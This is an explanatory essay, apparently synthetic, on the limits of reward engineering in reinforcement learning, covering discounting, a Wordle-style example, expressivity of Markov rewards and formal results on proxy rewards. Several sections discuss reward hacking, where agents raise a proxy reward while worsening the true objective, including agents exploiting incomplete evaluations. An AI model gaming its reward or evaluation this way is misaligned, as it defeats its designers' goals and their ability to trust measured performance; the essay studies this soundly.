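# The limits of reward engineering when a task needs long-range strategy

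## What a reward function does, and what makes a task strategic

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the *agent*, learns to make decisions by trial and error. The agent acts in an *environment*, such as a board game, a simulated robot or a web browser. At each step it observes the situation, takes an action and receives a number, the *reward*. The action changes the situation, and the cycle repeats until the run, called an *episode*, ends, for example because the game is over or the robot has fallen down. Training only shifts the agent's behaviour towards whatever has led to higher rewards, without showing it the right action.

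The *reward function* is the rule that produces those numbers, and a designer has to write it. For chess, the natural choice is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every move before the end. For a walking robot, it may be a small reward for forward motion at each step. Neither rule specifies how to play or walk. Much of the method's appeal is that the designer only needs to recognise success, and the agent learns how to achieve it. The drawback is that the designer must convey everything they want to the agent through one number per step.

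### Policy, return and value

A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to choose an action in each situation. Training changes the policy to raise the *return*, the sum of the rewards over an episode. Most systems discount later rewards, multiplying a reward that arrives k steps from now by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1.

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

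Discounting keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end, but it also makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a win 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 of a win now. Suppose the agent can take a reward of 1 now or give it up for a reward of 2 later. Waiting raises the return if the larger reward comes within 68 steps, and lowers it from the 69th step on. So a designer who picks γ for mathematical convenience also partly determines how far ahead the agent's strategy may reach.

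A *value function* gives the return an agent can expect from a given situation under a given policy. The same situation can be worth a lot under a policy that continues well from it and almost nothing under one that doesn't.

### Eight words and two guesses

A position from a game like Wordle can illustrate these terms and is small enough to work out by hand. In Wordle, the player has six guesses to find a secret five-letter word. After each guess, the game colours each letter green if it is in the right place, yellow if it belongs elsewhere in the word, and grey if it does not occur. According to *On Optimal Strategies for Wordle and General Guessing Games* (2023), the original game accepted 12,972 words as guesses but had only 2,315 possible secrets. A player may therefore guess a word that cannot be the answer, just to see the colours. *Reinforcement Learning Methods for Wordle* (2022)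 treats the puzzle as a sequential decision problem, the type that reinforcement learning addresses, because each guess changes what the player knows when choosing the next.

Suppose the agent has two guesses left and eight equally likely words still fit the colours so far: FIGHT, LIGHT, MIGHT, NIGHT, RIGHT, SIGHT, TIGHT and EIGHT. The agent gets 1 for finding the word and 0 otherwise. This is an *outcome reward*, which comes only at the end, for success or failure.

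The obvious plan is to guess one candidate and then another. The first guess wins one time in eight. A miss rules out only that one word, because the eight differ only in their first letter, so the second guess is a choice among seven:

$$\tfrac{1}{8} + \tfrac{7}{8}\times\tfrac{1}{7} = \tfrac{1}{4} = 25\%$$

The alternative is to play FILMS, which is not among the eight and cannot win. Its colours, however, tell several of the candidates apart.

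| Secret word | Colours for F, I, L, M, S | Words that still fit | Chance of winning with the last guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIGHT | green, green, grey, grey, grey | 1 | 1 |
| LIGHT | grey, green, yellow, grey, grey | 1 | 1 |
| MIGHT | grey, green, grey, yellow, grey | 1 | 1 |
| SIGHT | grey, green, grey, grey, yellow | 1 | 1 |
| EIGHT, NIGHT, RIGHT or TIGHT | grey, green, grey, grey, grey | 4 | 1/4 |

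Half the time the agent knows the answer, and half the time it picks one word from four:

$$\tfrac{4}{8}\times 1 + \tfrac{4}{8}\times\tfrac{1}{4} = \tfrac{5}{8} = 62.5\%$$

FILMS is a good guess, but FERNS is better. It singles out five of the eight words and leaves three together, which gives a 5/8 + 3/8 × 1/3 = 75% chance of winning. No guess can do better, because a guess has five letters and each can single out at most one word. Even so, the position has a value of 0.625 under the policy of playing FILMS and then the best remaining word, two and a half times its value of 0.25 under the obvious policy of guessing candidates.

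### Finding the move that mattered

An agent that wins after guessing FILMS receives a reward of 1 after its last guess and nothing after FILMS. *Credit assignment* means finding out which earlier actions caused a later outcome. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) attributes the difficulty to the fact that most decision problems take a long time to complete and feedback tends to come late, with little sign of which actions caused it. Its introductory example is a small network of states in which the agent chooses between two actions at every step and earns 1 for reaching one particular state. The first action alone determines whether it gets there. In a successful run, the later actions also come before the reward without contributing to it, so a learner that looks only at what preceded success will credit them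 too. Averaging over many episodes can correct this, but the number of episodes needed tends to rise with the number of decisions in each episode and the influence of luck.

The eight-word position adds a difficulty that averaging does not remove. Suppose an agent early in training has not yet learned to use the colours and just guesses candidates it hasn't tried. With two such guesses it wins 25% of the time. If it plays FILMS first, it has one real guess left and wins 1/8 of the time, or 12.5%. Its experience therefore teaches it to avoid FILMS, which is correct for its current policy. FILMS becomes the better opening only once the agent uses the colours properly in more than a quarter of its games (12.5% plus 50% times that share must exceed 25%). The agent has to learn the opening together with the skill that makes it good, because the outcome reward does not favour either one alone.

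### The reward and the designer's yardstick

The agent maximises its reward. The designer judges the trained agent by a measure of their own, such as how often the robot crosses the room or how many puzzles the program solves. The usual name for that measure is *fitness*, on the analogy of evolution. Reward and fitness can coincide, as they do when the eight-word agent gets an outcome reward. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, showed that a designer can sometimes get a fitter agent by keeping them apart. They defined the best reward function as the one whose agent turns out fittest after learning from it. In the notation of Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, this *reward design problem* is to find

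$$R^* = \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} F\big(\mathcal{A}_M(R)\big)$$

Here M is the environment, 𝓡 is the set of reward functions open to the designer, 𝒜 is the learning algorithm, which takes a reward function and returns a trained policy, and F is the fitness of that policy. Read from the inside out, the formula describes a procedure: pick a reward, train an agent on it, measure the agent's fitness, and keep the reward whose agent scores highest. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, write out a fuller version, which averages over a range of environments E and over the histories h that an agent A may live through while it learns in them:

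$$r_A^* = \arg\max_{r_A \in \mathcal{R}_A} \; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P(E)} \; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r_A),\, E\rangle} \big[ F(h) \big]$$

Neither formula requires the reward to resemble the fitness. If fitness itself is one of the available rewards, the best available reward does at least as well as fitness. Whether it does better depends on how well the agent learns.

Singh and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. An agent's fitness was the number of steps on which it was not hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Across 3,240 reward functions, the most literal kind, which rewarded the agent for not being hungry and gave zero otherwise, did very poorly. The best one also penalised thirst itself, giving −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was only hungry. Every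 reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one penalised thirst, and the size of the penalty mattered a good deal. Fitness peaked at 0.04, and rewards that made drinking too attractive produced agents that were seldom thirsty but did not eat often enough.

The second experiment lengthened the delay. Food came in boxes, which stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of the agent's life. The best reward function gave a hungry agent slightly more reward for opening a box than for its other actions. Agents with this function spent that first half of their lives learning to open boxes, so they could eat as soon as food appeared.

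Rewarding an intermediate step can therefore help a limited learner, but too large a reward can hurt it. The experimenters found the right amounts by searching thousands of candidate reward functions in a tiny world where they could measure fitness exactly. A designer with a slow simulator usually tries only a handful, revising the reward after checking how the trained agent behaves.

The designer's measure of fitness may itself only approximate what the designer wants, which is called the *true objective* whether or not anyone can write it down. The *proxy reward* is the reward the agent trains on. *Reward hacking* means gaining more proxy reward while doing worse on the true objective. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) cite a boat in a racing game that spins in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track.

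### What makes a task strategic

A task calls for strategy when the best action now depends on consequences well beyond the next reward. In the simplest case, the reward is delayed. An opening move in chess may decide the result forty moves later, but until the game ends the outcome reward is zero whatever the agent does. A short-sighted agent therefore has no reason to prefer the good move or to avoid it.

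Early sacrifice is worse, because it gives a short-sighted agent a reason to avoid the good move. For example, a chess player gives up a piece for an attack, or a robot that collects cans stops collecting to recharge its battery. The immediate result makes the good move look bad until the agent has learned the later moves that make up for the loss.

Guessing FILMS is a sacrifice of this sort, made to gain information. This differs from the exploration that every reinforcement learner does in training, when it tries unfamiliar actions to find out how good they are. That exploration can taper off once the policy is good, but a perfect player of the eight-word position would still use the first guess to gather information in every game, because every game hides a new word.

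Some tasks also have opponents who respond, so the value of a move depends on who is replying. In noughts and crosses, a player that assumes a perfect opponent will avoid every position from which it could lose, including those where the actual opponent always blunders. An agent that trains against one opponent learns values that hold for that opponent. If the opponent changes or adapts to the agent's habits, the best policy can change even though the reward function stays the same.

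The eight-word position is a very mild case of a strategic task because it has no opponent and a delay of only one move. It is useful because anyone can calculate the true value of every guess and compare a proposed reward with it.

### Three possible limits

Reward design can fail on such a task for three reasons, each corresponding to a different part of the formula for the reward design problem.

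The set 𝓡 may contain no reward function that expresses the goal, meaning one whose best policy is the policy the designer wants. Revising the reward then won't help unless the designer enlarges 𝓡. A standard reward function assigns a number to each situation and action, and the return is the sum of those numbers. A goal that concerns the pattern of a whole episode may not reduce to such a sum.

A limit of specification arises when a suitable reward exists but the designer cannot write it. People can often recognize a tidy room without being able to define tidiness in code. They write a proxy instead, and the agent may hack it. In the formula, the search over 𝓡 stops at the wrong R.

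A limit of learning occurs when the reward is right but the algorithm 𝒜 fails to find the policy that maximises it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of methods that use language models to write and revise rewards, gives the example of a robot rewarded only when it completes its task. This reward matches the goal but can be too rare to learn from. The paper also describes reward design as a trade-off between rewards that are easy to optimise but poorly aligned with the designer's intention and rewards that are well aligned but hard to optimise. In the terms used here, this is a trade-off between specification and learning.

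*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) had earlier sorted machine learning accidents similarly, into cases where the designer chose the wrong objective, cases where the right objective required too many resources to evaluate often, and cases where the objective was right but the learning went wrong. Its categories leave out goals that no objective function could capture.

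A designer can tell some of these limits apart by measuring the trained agent's return and its fitness. If the return is close to the highest possible and the fitness is low, the reward is at fault. If the return is well below what a better policy would earn, the learning is at least partly at fault. But an agent that maximises the wrong reward looks the same whether or not a right one exists, so no single training run can distinguish a limit of expression from a limit of specification. Distinguishing them requires a mathematical argument about the whole set of reward functions.

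In the eight-word position, a reward of 1 for finding the word expresses the goal exactly and is easy to write. Only the learning can fail, as it does at first for the agent that ignores the colours. Designers usually fix this by also rewarding progress before the outcome is known, but that added reward is again a proxy for the goal.

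## Whether a reward function can express a strategic objective at all

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, proposed the *reward hypothesis* in 2004. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of one numerical signal, the reward. If he is right, a suitable reward function exists for every goal, and a designer whose agent misbehaves only has to keep looking for it.

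In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) made a claim about intelligence rather than goals. They proposed that an agent maximising even a simple reward in a rich environment would have to acquire perception, memory, planning and social skill. A squirrel that minimises hunger, for example, has to recognise good nuts and remember where it hid them. They also pointed to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi. Earlier Go research had treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems with separate objectives. AlphaZero's reward was 0 until the last move, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, and it found new openings and learned to play safe when ahead.

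Someone can accept all of this and still reject the reward hypothesis, because a reward may produce a very capable agent without producing the behaviour a particular designer wanted.

### Two gates and no suitable reward

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) tested the reward hypothesis in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They let a designer state a goal as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of *trajectories*, the sequences of situations and actions an agent may go through. They then asked whether any reward function gives returns that match the designer's stated goal. They considered only *Markov* rewards, the standard kind in reinforcement learning, which depend on the current situation, the action and perhaps the next situation, but on nothing earlier.

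For each way of stating a task that it considers, "On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" finds cases that no Markov reward can express. Its main example has two situations and two actions, and the designer accepts any policy that uses each action exactly once. In a military version, an army comes to two gates in turn and can attack or hold at each. The designer wants it to attack exactly one gate and doesn't mind which. Let a and h be the rewards for attacking and holding at the first gate, and A and H the rewards at the second.

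| Policy | Return | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Attack, then hold | a + γH | yes |
| Hold, then attack | h + γA | yes |
| Attack both | a + γA | no |
| Hold both | h + γH | no |

Each acceptable policy must earn more than each unacceptable one, so the returns of the two acceptable policies must add up to more than those of the two unacceptable ones. But both pairs add up to a + h + γ(A + H), so no choice of the four rewards or γ works. Rewards that favor holding at the second gate favor it whatever the army did at the first.

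Such cases are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four situations and three actions, and in nearly every setting a Markov reward could express only some of the sets. The share it could express fell as the policies within a set became less alike. Abel and colleagues also provided an efficient algorithm that takes a fully known environment and a task, and either returns a working reward function or reports that none exists, so a designer can find out whether further revision is pointless. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) informally restate the result as saying that every finite environment has tasks no Markov reward can express. This is too strong, because in an environment with only one situation the designer can reward the acceptable actions.

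Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, show that a reward function can single out any one policy as the best, provided the policy always takes the same action in the same situation. For example, giving the army a reward of 1 for attacking the first gate and 1 for holding at the second makes attack-then-hold the unique best policy. But rewarding each correct action requires the designer to know the correct actions already, and in chess that would mean having solved the game. Skalse and Abate add that agents in complex environments often can't find the best policy. The reward then has to rank the imperfect policies correctly too, since training will produce one of those.

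### Balance, caution and the way back

By this stricter standard, Skalse and Abate found that most goals in three familiar families fail.

Some strategic objectives combine several goals. Suppose a government cares about prosperity and security and judges a plan by the lower of the two totals. One plan yields 10 units of prosperity and no security, another yields the reverse, and a third yields 4 of each. The government prefers the third. A reward that adds the two goals with equal weights scores the plans 10, 10 and 8, and giving either goal more weight only helps the plan that specialises in it. Skalse and Abate proved that a Markov reward can reproduce a combination of objectives only if the combination is equivalent to a weighted sum. Apart from degenerate cases, this excludes strict priorities, counting how many thresholds a policy meets, and maximising one quantity subject to a minimum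 for another. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) had reached a similar conclusion in *Scalar reward is not enough*, a reply to Silver and colleagues, but they used qualitative argument and biological evidence rather than proof.

The designer could instead set each year's reward to the worse of that year's two figures. This is an ordinary reward, but it expresses a different goal. A government that builds up security for two years and prosperity for the next two may end with balanced totals and still receive no reward in any year.

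The second family involves caution about risk. A cautious person may prefer a certain 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists usually model this with a utility function that flattens out, so that each extra unit counts for less. Skalse and Abate proved that for any discount factor of at least 0.5, no Markov reward has a return that equals a flattened version of another reward's return on every conceivable trajectory. A cautious agent's best choice can depend on how much it has already won, whereas a Markov reward always has a best policy that depends only on the current situation. Exceptions exist in particular environments, such as those where paths branch and never rejoin, because the current situation then reveals the whole past.

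Silver and colleagues nevertheless list risk-averse utilities among the things a reward can represent. The two claims are compatible because the reward in Silver and colleagues' set-up comes from the environment and, unlike a Markov reward, can depend on the whole history.

The last family, which Skalse and Abate call *modal*, concerns what the agent could do. For example, an agent may be instructed to always be able to return to its starting point. Rewarding it for returning would not express this goal, because the agent never has to return. In a known environment, the designer can list every situation with no way back and penalise entering it. But the list changes with the environment, and Skalse and Abate proved that no single reward function expresses a genuinely modal goal in all environments. They consider the list a poor solution even where it exists, because reinforcement learning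 is supposed to work in unknown environments.

They conclude that for some goals, repeatedly redesigning an ordinary reward won't reliably produce the desired behaviour, even with careful specification and shaping. For these goals, the designer needs a different kind of learning algorithm. Such algorithms already exist for some goals in each family.

### When the hypothesis holds

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) identified exactly which goals a Markov reward can express. They use *history* to mean a complete record of what an agent observed and did, and they describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories and between gambles over histories. A Markov reward can express those preferences if and only if the preferences meet five conditions.

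Four of the conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

- The designer can compare any two prospects, even if the verdict is that they are equally good (completeness).
- The preferences don't run in a circle (transitivity).
- Mixing two prospects with the same chance of some third prospect doesn't change which is better (independence).
- If one prospect is better than a second and the second better than a third, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one (continuity).

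Together these guarantee that a number, the utility u, can stand for how good each history is. The fifth condition, *temporal γ-indifference*, concerns time. Putting the same step t in front of two histories may shrink the preference between them by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1, but may not reverse it. With all five in place, the utility of a history splits into a reward for its first step and the discounted utility of the rest:

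$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

The two-gates goal breaks the fifth condition, because the better choice at the second gate, attack or hold, is the opposite of the choice made at the first. A spending limit can break independence. Suppose plan A earns 5 and balances the budget, plan B earns 8 but overspends by 2, and plan C earns nothing but saves 2. A designer who insists that the budget balance on average prefers A to B. But if the choice is between an even chance of A or C and an even chance of B or C, the designer prefers the mixture with B, because it also balances the budget on average and earns an average of 4, compared with 2.5 for the mixture with A.

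Psychologists have shown in many experiments that people often break these conditions, but Bowling and colleagues treat how people behave as a separate matter from which goals they can state. Completeness seems harder to defend, because a designer may have no view on how much justice is worth a given amount of mercy, which is different from finding the two equally good. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a reward function can encode a goal only if people can compare all the values involved and measure them on one scale.

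The hypothesis is true of a goal exactly when the goal meets all five conditions. People still disagree about whether a designer can reasonably hold a goal that violates any of them.

### Giving the reward a memory

The problem at the gates disappears if the reward can depend on the past. The designer splits the second gate into two situations, one for an army that has attacked and one for an army that has held, and gives a reward of 1 for doing the opposite. An ordinary reward works once there are three situations instead of two.

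Bowling and colleagues show that a similar move always succeeds when the preferences meet the first four conditions. At each step, the designer pays the agent the change in the utility of its history so far:

$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$$

Over an episode the intermediate terms cancel, so the rewards sum to the utility of the complete history minus a constant. But the reward at each step may depend on everything that has happened so far. If each step can go in ten ways, there are 10²⁰ possible histories of 20 steps, and an agent that treats each one as a new situation will hardly ever see the same one twice. For this reason Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards based on arbitrary histories are a reasonable target for learning. Bowling and colleagues note that an agent or observer with limited resources may not be able to compute such rewards.

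A reward function can express an objective that depends on the past much more easily when a short summary of that past is enough. A cautious gambler needs only a running total. Chess also needs a little memory, because a player can claim a draw when a position occurs for the third time, and the board doesn't show earlier positions. The designer knows what to record in these cases, but in a long negotiation or a military campaign, working out which past events matter may be most of the problem.

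Memory doesn't make every goal expressible as a reward function. It doesn't help when the designer can't make a needed comparison, and a limit on average spending still violates independence. Modal goals also remain a problem, because a record of what the agent did doesn't determine what else it could have done.

### Winning, keeping options open and governing well

A reward function can easily express the objective of winning a game. With the usual chess rewards of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and no discounting, the expected return is the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. The designer only has to decide how much a draw is worth. A value of 0 makes a draw worth the same as an even chance of winning or losing. This is wrong for a player who needs only a draw to win a tournament, but that player can give draws a higher value.

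For chess, Go or the eight-word puzzle, then, the limit must have another source, such as the difficulty of learning from a reward that arrives only at the end. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives a harder example, the adventure game Zelda. According to the paper, no known way of splitting a value function into a hierarchy of smaller ones solves a problem of that size, even when the reward for finishing is perfectly formulated. The paper attributes this to the reward hypothesis and proposes abandoning reward functions. But a perfectly formulated reward already expresses the objective, so the example shows a limit of learning.

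If a designer values open options for their own sake, "keep your options open" is a modal goal, meaning that it concerns what the agent could do. In a board game with known rules, a program can count the available moves and reward the player for each one, but that reward won't carry over to an environment whose rules the designer doesn't know. If the designer values open options only as a means to winning, they need no separate reward. A player that maximises its chance of winning will keep its options open whenever doing so raises that chance, provided it learns to recognise when that is.

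It is less clear whether a reward function can express "govern well". The goal seems to involve minimum standards, priorities and values that people struggle to compare, all of which are hard to capture in a single reward. No theorem shows that a reward can't express it, because nobody has stated the goal precisely enough to test. A designer can always choose weights for income, safety and liberty and train on the total, but whether the result counts as governing well is a question about specification.

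### The discount is part of the goal

Even a game's outcome reward must be undiscounted to express the goal of winning exactly. Suppose an agent gets 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. At the earlier discount of 0.99, a certain win 100 moves away is worth 0.37, while an even chance of winning after 10 moves is worth 0.45. An agent that maximises its return will take the even chance, although the designer wanted it to win as often as possible.

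The same happens with a large payoff at the end of a long plan. A reward of 10 after 300 steps is worth

$$10 \times 0.99^{300} \approx 0.49$$

which is less than an immediate reward of 1. An agent that must choose between them should take the 1. More training or a better algorithm will only make it do so more reliably. With γ = 0.999 the same payoff is worth 7.4, and the agent should wait. The reward function is identical in both cases, but the two discount factors define different goals.

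In Bowling and colleagues' theorem, the designer's preferences determine the discount. A designer who prefers a reward of 10 after 300 steps to a reward of 1 now needs a constant discount above roughly 0.992, so 0.99 is too low. Abel and colleagues instead treat the discount as part of the environment in their main analysis, and many designers likewise take it from their software and adjust only the rewards. At a discount of 0.99, raising the delayed reward from 10 to 21 gives it a discounted value of 1.03, just enough for the agent to choose it over the immediate 1. If the plan takes 400 steps instead, that value falls to 0.38, and the agent goes back to taking the 1.

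## Why an almost correct reward can still be exploited

Even when some reward function fits the goal (the *true reward*), the designer may write down a slightly different one (the *proxy*). The agent trains on the proxy, so the designer would like a guarantee that raising the proxy return never lowers the true return. To formalize this, Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, so that switching from one policy to the other raises the proxy return but lowers the true return. The functions are *unhackable* if no such pair exists.

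An unhackable proxy can assign equal value to two policies that the true reward ranks differently. A proxy that assigns equal value to every policy is also unhackable, but the theorem excludes such *trivial* rewards because they give the agent no reason to prefer one policy over another.

### A nearly correct reward for two rooms

A hypothetical robot cleans the kitchen, cleans the bedroom or stands idle at each step. The true reward per step is 3 for cleaning the kitchen, 2 for cleaning the bedroom and 0 for standing idle. The designer's proxy gives 3, 1 and 0. The proxy ranks the three activities correctly, and always cleaning the kitchen is the best policy under both rewards.

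If the robot spends a share x of its steps in the kitchen and a share y in the bedroom, its average true reward per step is 3x + 2y and its average proxy reward is 3x + y. Suppose training changes the policy as follows.

| | Kitchen (x) | Bedroom (y) | Idle | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| After | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

The proxy reward rises by 0.1 and the true reward falls by 0.1, so the two rewards are hackable.

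On a graph where each point is a policy, with x across and y up, policies with equal true reward lie on lines that fall 1.5 units for every unit to the right. Policies with equal proxy reward lie on lines that fall 3 units. One line of each kind passes through every point, and between the two lines is a wedge of policies with more proxy reward and less true reward than the policy at that point. Moving 0.1 right and 0.2 down leads into this wedge, as does any shorter move in the same direction, so even a very small circle around the starting point contains an exploit. The wedge disappears only if the lines are parallel and both rewards increase in the same direction, but then the two rewards rank all policies identically.

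The same geometry works in larger environments because return is linear in how often the agent takes each action in each situation:

$$J_R(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

Here F^π(s,a) is the *visit count*, the expected number of times that policy π takes action a in situation s, with later visits discounted. A set of policies contains an *open set* if, around some policy, it includes every sufficiently small change to the action probabilities. Skalse and colleagues proved that the visit counts of such a set can vary in every available direction, so some of them always fall inside the wedge. Two non-trivial rewards are therefore unhackable on such a set only if they rank its policies identically.

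The theorem still applies when a designer considers only policies that already score well, or only those that are nearly deterministic, because both sets contain open sets. Take two high-scoring policies in the two-room example. A robot that spends 96% of its time in the kitchen and 4% in the bedroom has a true reward of 2.96 and a proxy reward of 2.92. If it instead spends 98% in the kitchen and 2% idle, both rewards are 2.94. The true and proxy rewards still rank these two policies differently, but choosing the one with the higher proxy reward lowers the true reward by only 0.02.

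### When the agent has only finitely many policies

Skalse and colleagues also describe a robot that decides whether to clean each of three rooms. It must choose one of eight plans and cannot randomize between them. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each room is unhackable, because any two rooms are worth more than any one. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it gives a higher reward for cleaning the attic and bedroom, truly worth 2.5, than for cleaning only the kitchen, worth 3.

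They claimed that a useful unhackable proxy exists for every finite set of policies, provided at least two of the policies have different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this condition to require that the visit counts not all lie on one line. Under that condition, every reward function has a non-trivial partner that is unhackable with it but ranks the policies differently.

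The proof gradually turns the true reward into its opposite. Some pair of policies must become tied before any pair reverses. The reward at the first tie is the partner, unless it ties every policy, as it does when the visit counts lie on a line. For example, suppose the two-room robot can only clean the kitchen all the time, clean the bedroom all the time, or split its time equally. Any reward must either rank the equal split between the other two or tie all three, so two non-trivial rewards either agree completely or reverse each other.

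A finite environment has finitely many deterministic policies, so unhackable proxies usually exist for that set. But many learning algorithms adjust the probabilities of actions, so they search an open set of policies again. The designer also can't tell from the finite result which proxy to write. In the three-room house, the designer has to know whether the kitchen is worth 2 or 3, and someone who knew that could have put it in the reward.

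### Paying for what the designer can measure

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled a similar problem with employees. They showed that when some of an employee's tasks are easier to measure than others, incentives shift effort towards those tasks. A school that pays teachers by test scores, for example, may get more test practice and less teaching of what the tests miss.

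Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this model to AI agents. They start from five axioms:

- The quality of the agent's work has N dimensions, at least two.
- The evaluation covers only K of them, fewer than N.
- The agent's behaviour responds to the evaluation.
- The agent has a limited budget of effort.
- An agent with T tools has at least T + αT(T − 1)/2 quality dimensions, because many pairs of tools interact. The constant α is the share of pairs that do.

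They also assume that the agent behaves as if it were maximising a weighted sum of the qualities, with weights

$$\tilde w_i = \begin{cases}\lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if the evaluation covers dimension } i\\ (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The designer's weight is w, the evaluation's weight is r, and λ is the degree to which the evaluation, rather than the designer's own priorities, drives the agent. Dimensions the evaluation doesn't cover have the lowest weight relative to their true importance, so the agent puts too little effort into them. This conclusion follows if the best plan and the agent both put some effort into every dimension. It can fail if the best plan puts all the effort into one covered dimension, because the agent may then follow that plan exactly.

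Wang and Huang also claim that hacking grows more severe "structurally and without bound" as agents get more tools. They argue that the number of quality dimensions grows with the square of the number of tools, while the evaluation budget grows more slowly, so the share of dimensions it covers falls towards zero. This conclusion follows directly from the two assumed growth rates. It would not hold if the evaluation budget grew as fast as the number of dimensions, though Wang and Huang consider this unsustainable.

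The claim about severity needs a further assumption. It is inferred from the paper's first result, which proves that distortion exists whenever coverage is incomplete, but not that it increases as coverage falls. A worked example shows this gap. In the example, every tool and every pair of tools adds one dimension, all dimensions are equally important, and the evaluation covers five dimensions per tool. Quality grows with the square root of effort, and λ is 0.5. The last two columns give the loss as a share of the best achievable result.

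| Tools | Dimensions | Covered | Loss if covered dimensions get their true weights | Loss if covered dimensions get the weight of all dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 91% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 5,050 | 10% | 3.5% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 500,500 | 1% | 0.5% | 80% |

When the evaluation rewards each covered dimension at its true weight, the loss peaks at 5.7% with a third of the dimensions covered. It shrinks as coverage falls further, because almost all dimensions are then equally neglected and the agent divides its effort among them almost correctly. The loss approaches 100% in the last column because the evaluation concentrates the weight of the whole task on a smaller and smaller part of it. Some real evaluations may concentrate weight this way, but the axioms don't imply it.

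Wang and Huang consider the objection that one evaluator could judge the agent's whole performance. They reply that such an evaluator produces a single score and therefore covers a single dimension. But a single score can cover many dimensions if it responds to everything the designer cares about. The designer's objective in their own model is a single number, a weighted sum of every quality, and an agent rewarded with that number would weight every quality correctly. The outcome reward in chess is also one number, given at the end, and it reflects every move that affects the result.

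### How much the designer would have to specify

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information a reward must contain for a very capable agent to optimise it safely. They study rewards that depend on the outcome, not on how the agent brought it about. They assume the agent knows its environment and picks the policy that maximises the proxy reward.

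They define catastrophe by comparison with two baselines. A robot running an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot maximising an arbitrary reward would rearrange the world to suit that reward, which they expect to be far worse. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between the two.

Their simplest case has outcomes that are either safe, with a value of 1, or unsafe, with a value of 0. Each outcome is safe with probability p_safe, and the agent can bring it about with probability p_att. To reach an average value of V, the proxy must carry at least this many bits of information about the true reward:

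$$\frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\left[V\log_2\frac{V}{p_{\text{safe}}} + (1-V)\log_2\frac{1-V}{1-p_{\text{safe}}}\right]$$

Suppose one outcome in a hundred is safe, the agent can attain one in a million, and the designer wants a value of 0.5. The bracket comes to 2.33 bits and the total to 2.3 million bits. The multiplier is so large because the designer doesn't know which outcomes the agent can attain. The agent will take the highest-ranked outcome it can attain, so the proxy has to rank safe outcomes highly across roughly a million alternatives.

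Yet 2.3 million bits is only about 290 kilobytes. For a coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that a sufficient list might contain millions or billions of outcomes. They offer these numbers only as illustrations. The terabyte figure is also a poor guide to the bracket in the formula, which is the number of bits needed to pick out a safe outcome rather than describe it in full. Even if only one outcome in a trillion were safe, the bracket would be about 19 bits.

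The conclusion also relies heavily on the assumption that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. If they are, an agent that learns one outcome is good learns nothing about any other, and the true reward can only be written as a huge table with a separate entry for each outcome. Human goals are often much more regular. For example, the one-sentence rule that checkmate wins determines the value of an enormous number of chess games.

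A second theorem allows for some regularity by grouping outcomes with the same reward. The result then depends on the agent's chance of reaching a group. Marklund and colleagues doubt that this helps much, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable together. If the agent can reach either every outcome in a group or none, reaching the group is no easier than reaching a particular member. That assumption is plausible for near-identical software logs but not for won games of chess. An opponent's replies rule out most winning games, but a strong player needs only one of those that remain. If "White wins" is a single group that the player can nearly always reach, the multiplier is close to 1 and a few bits are enough.

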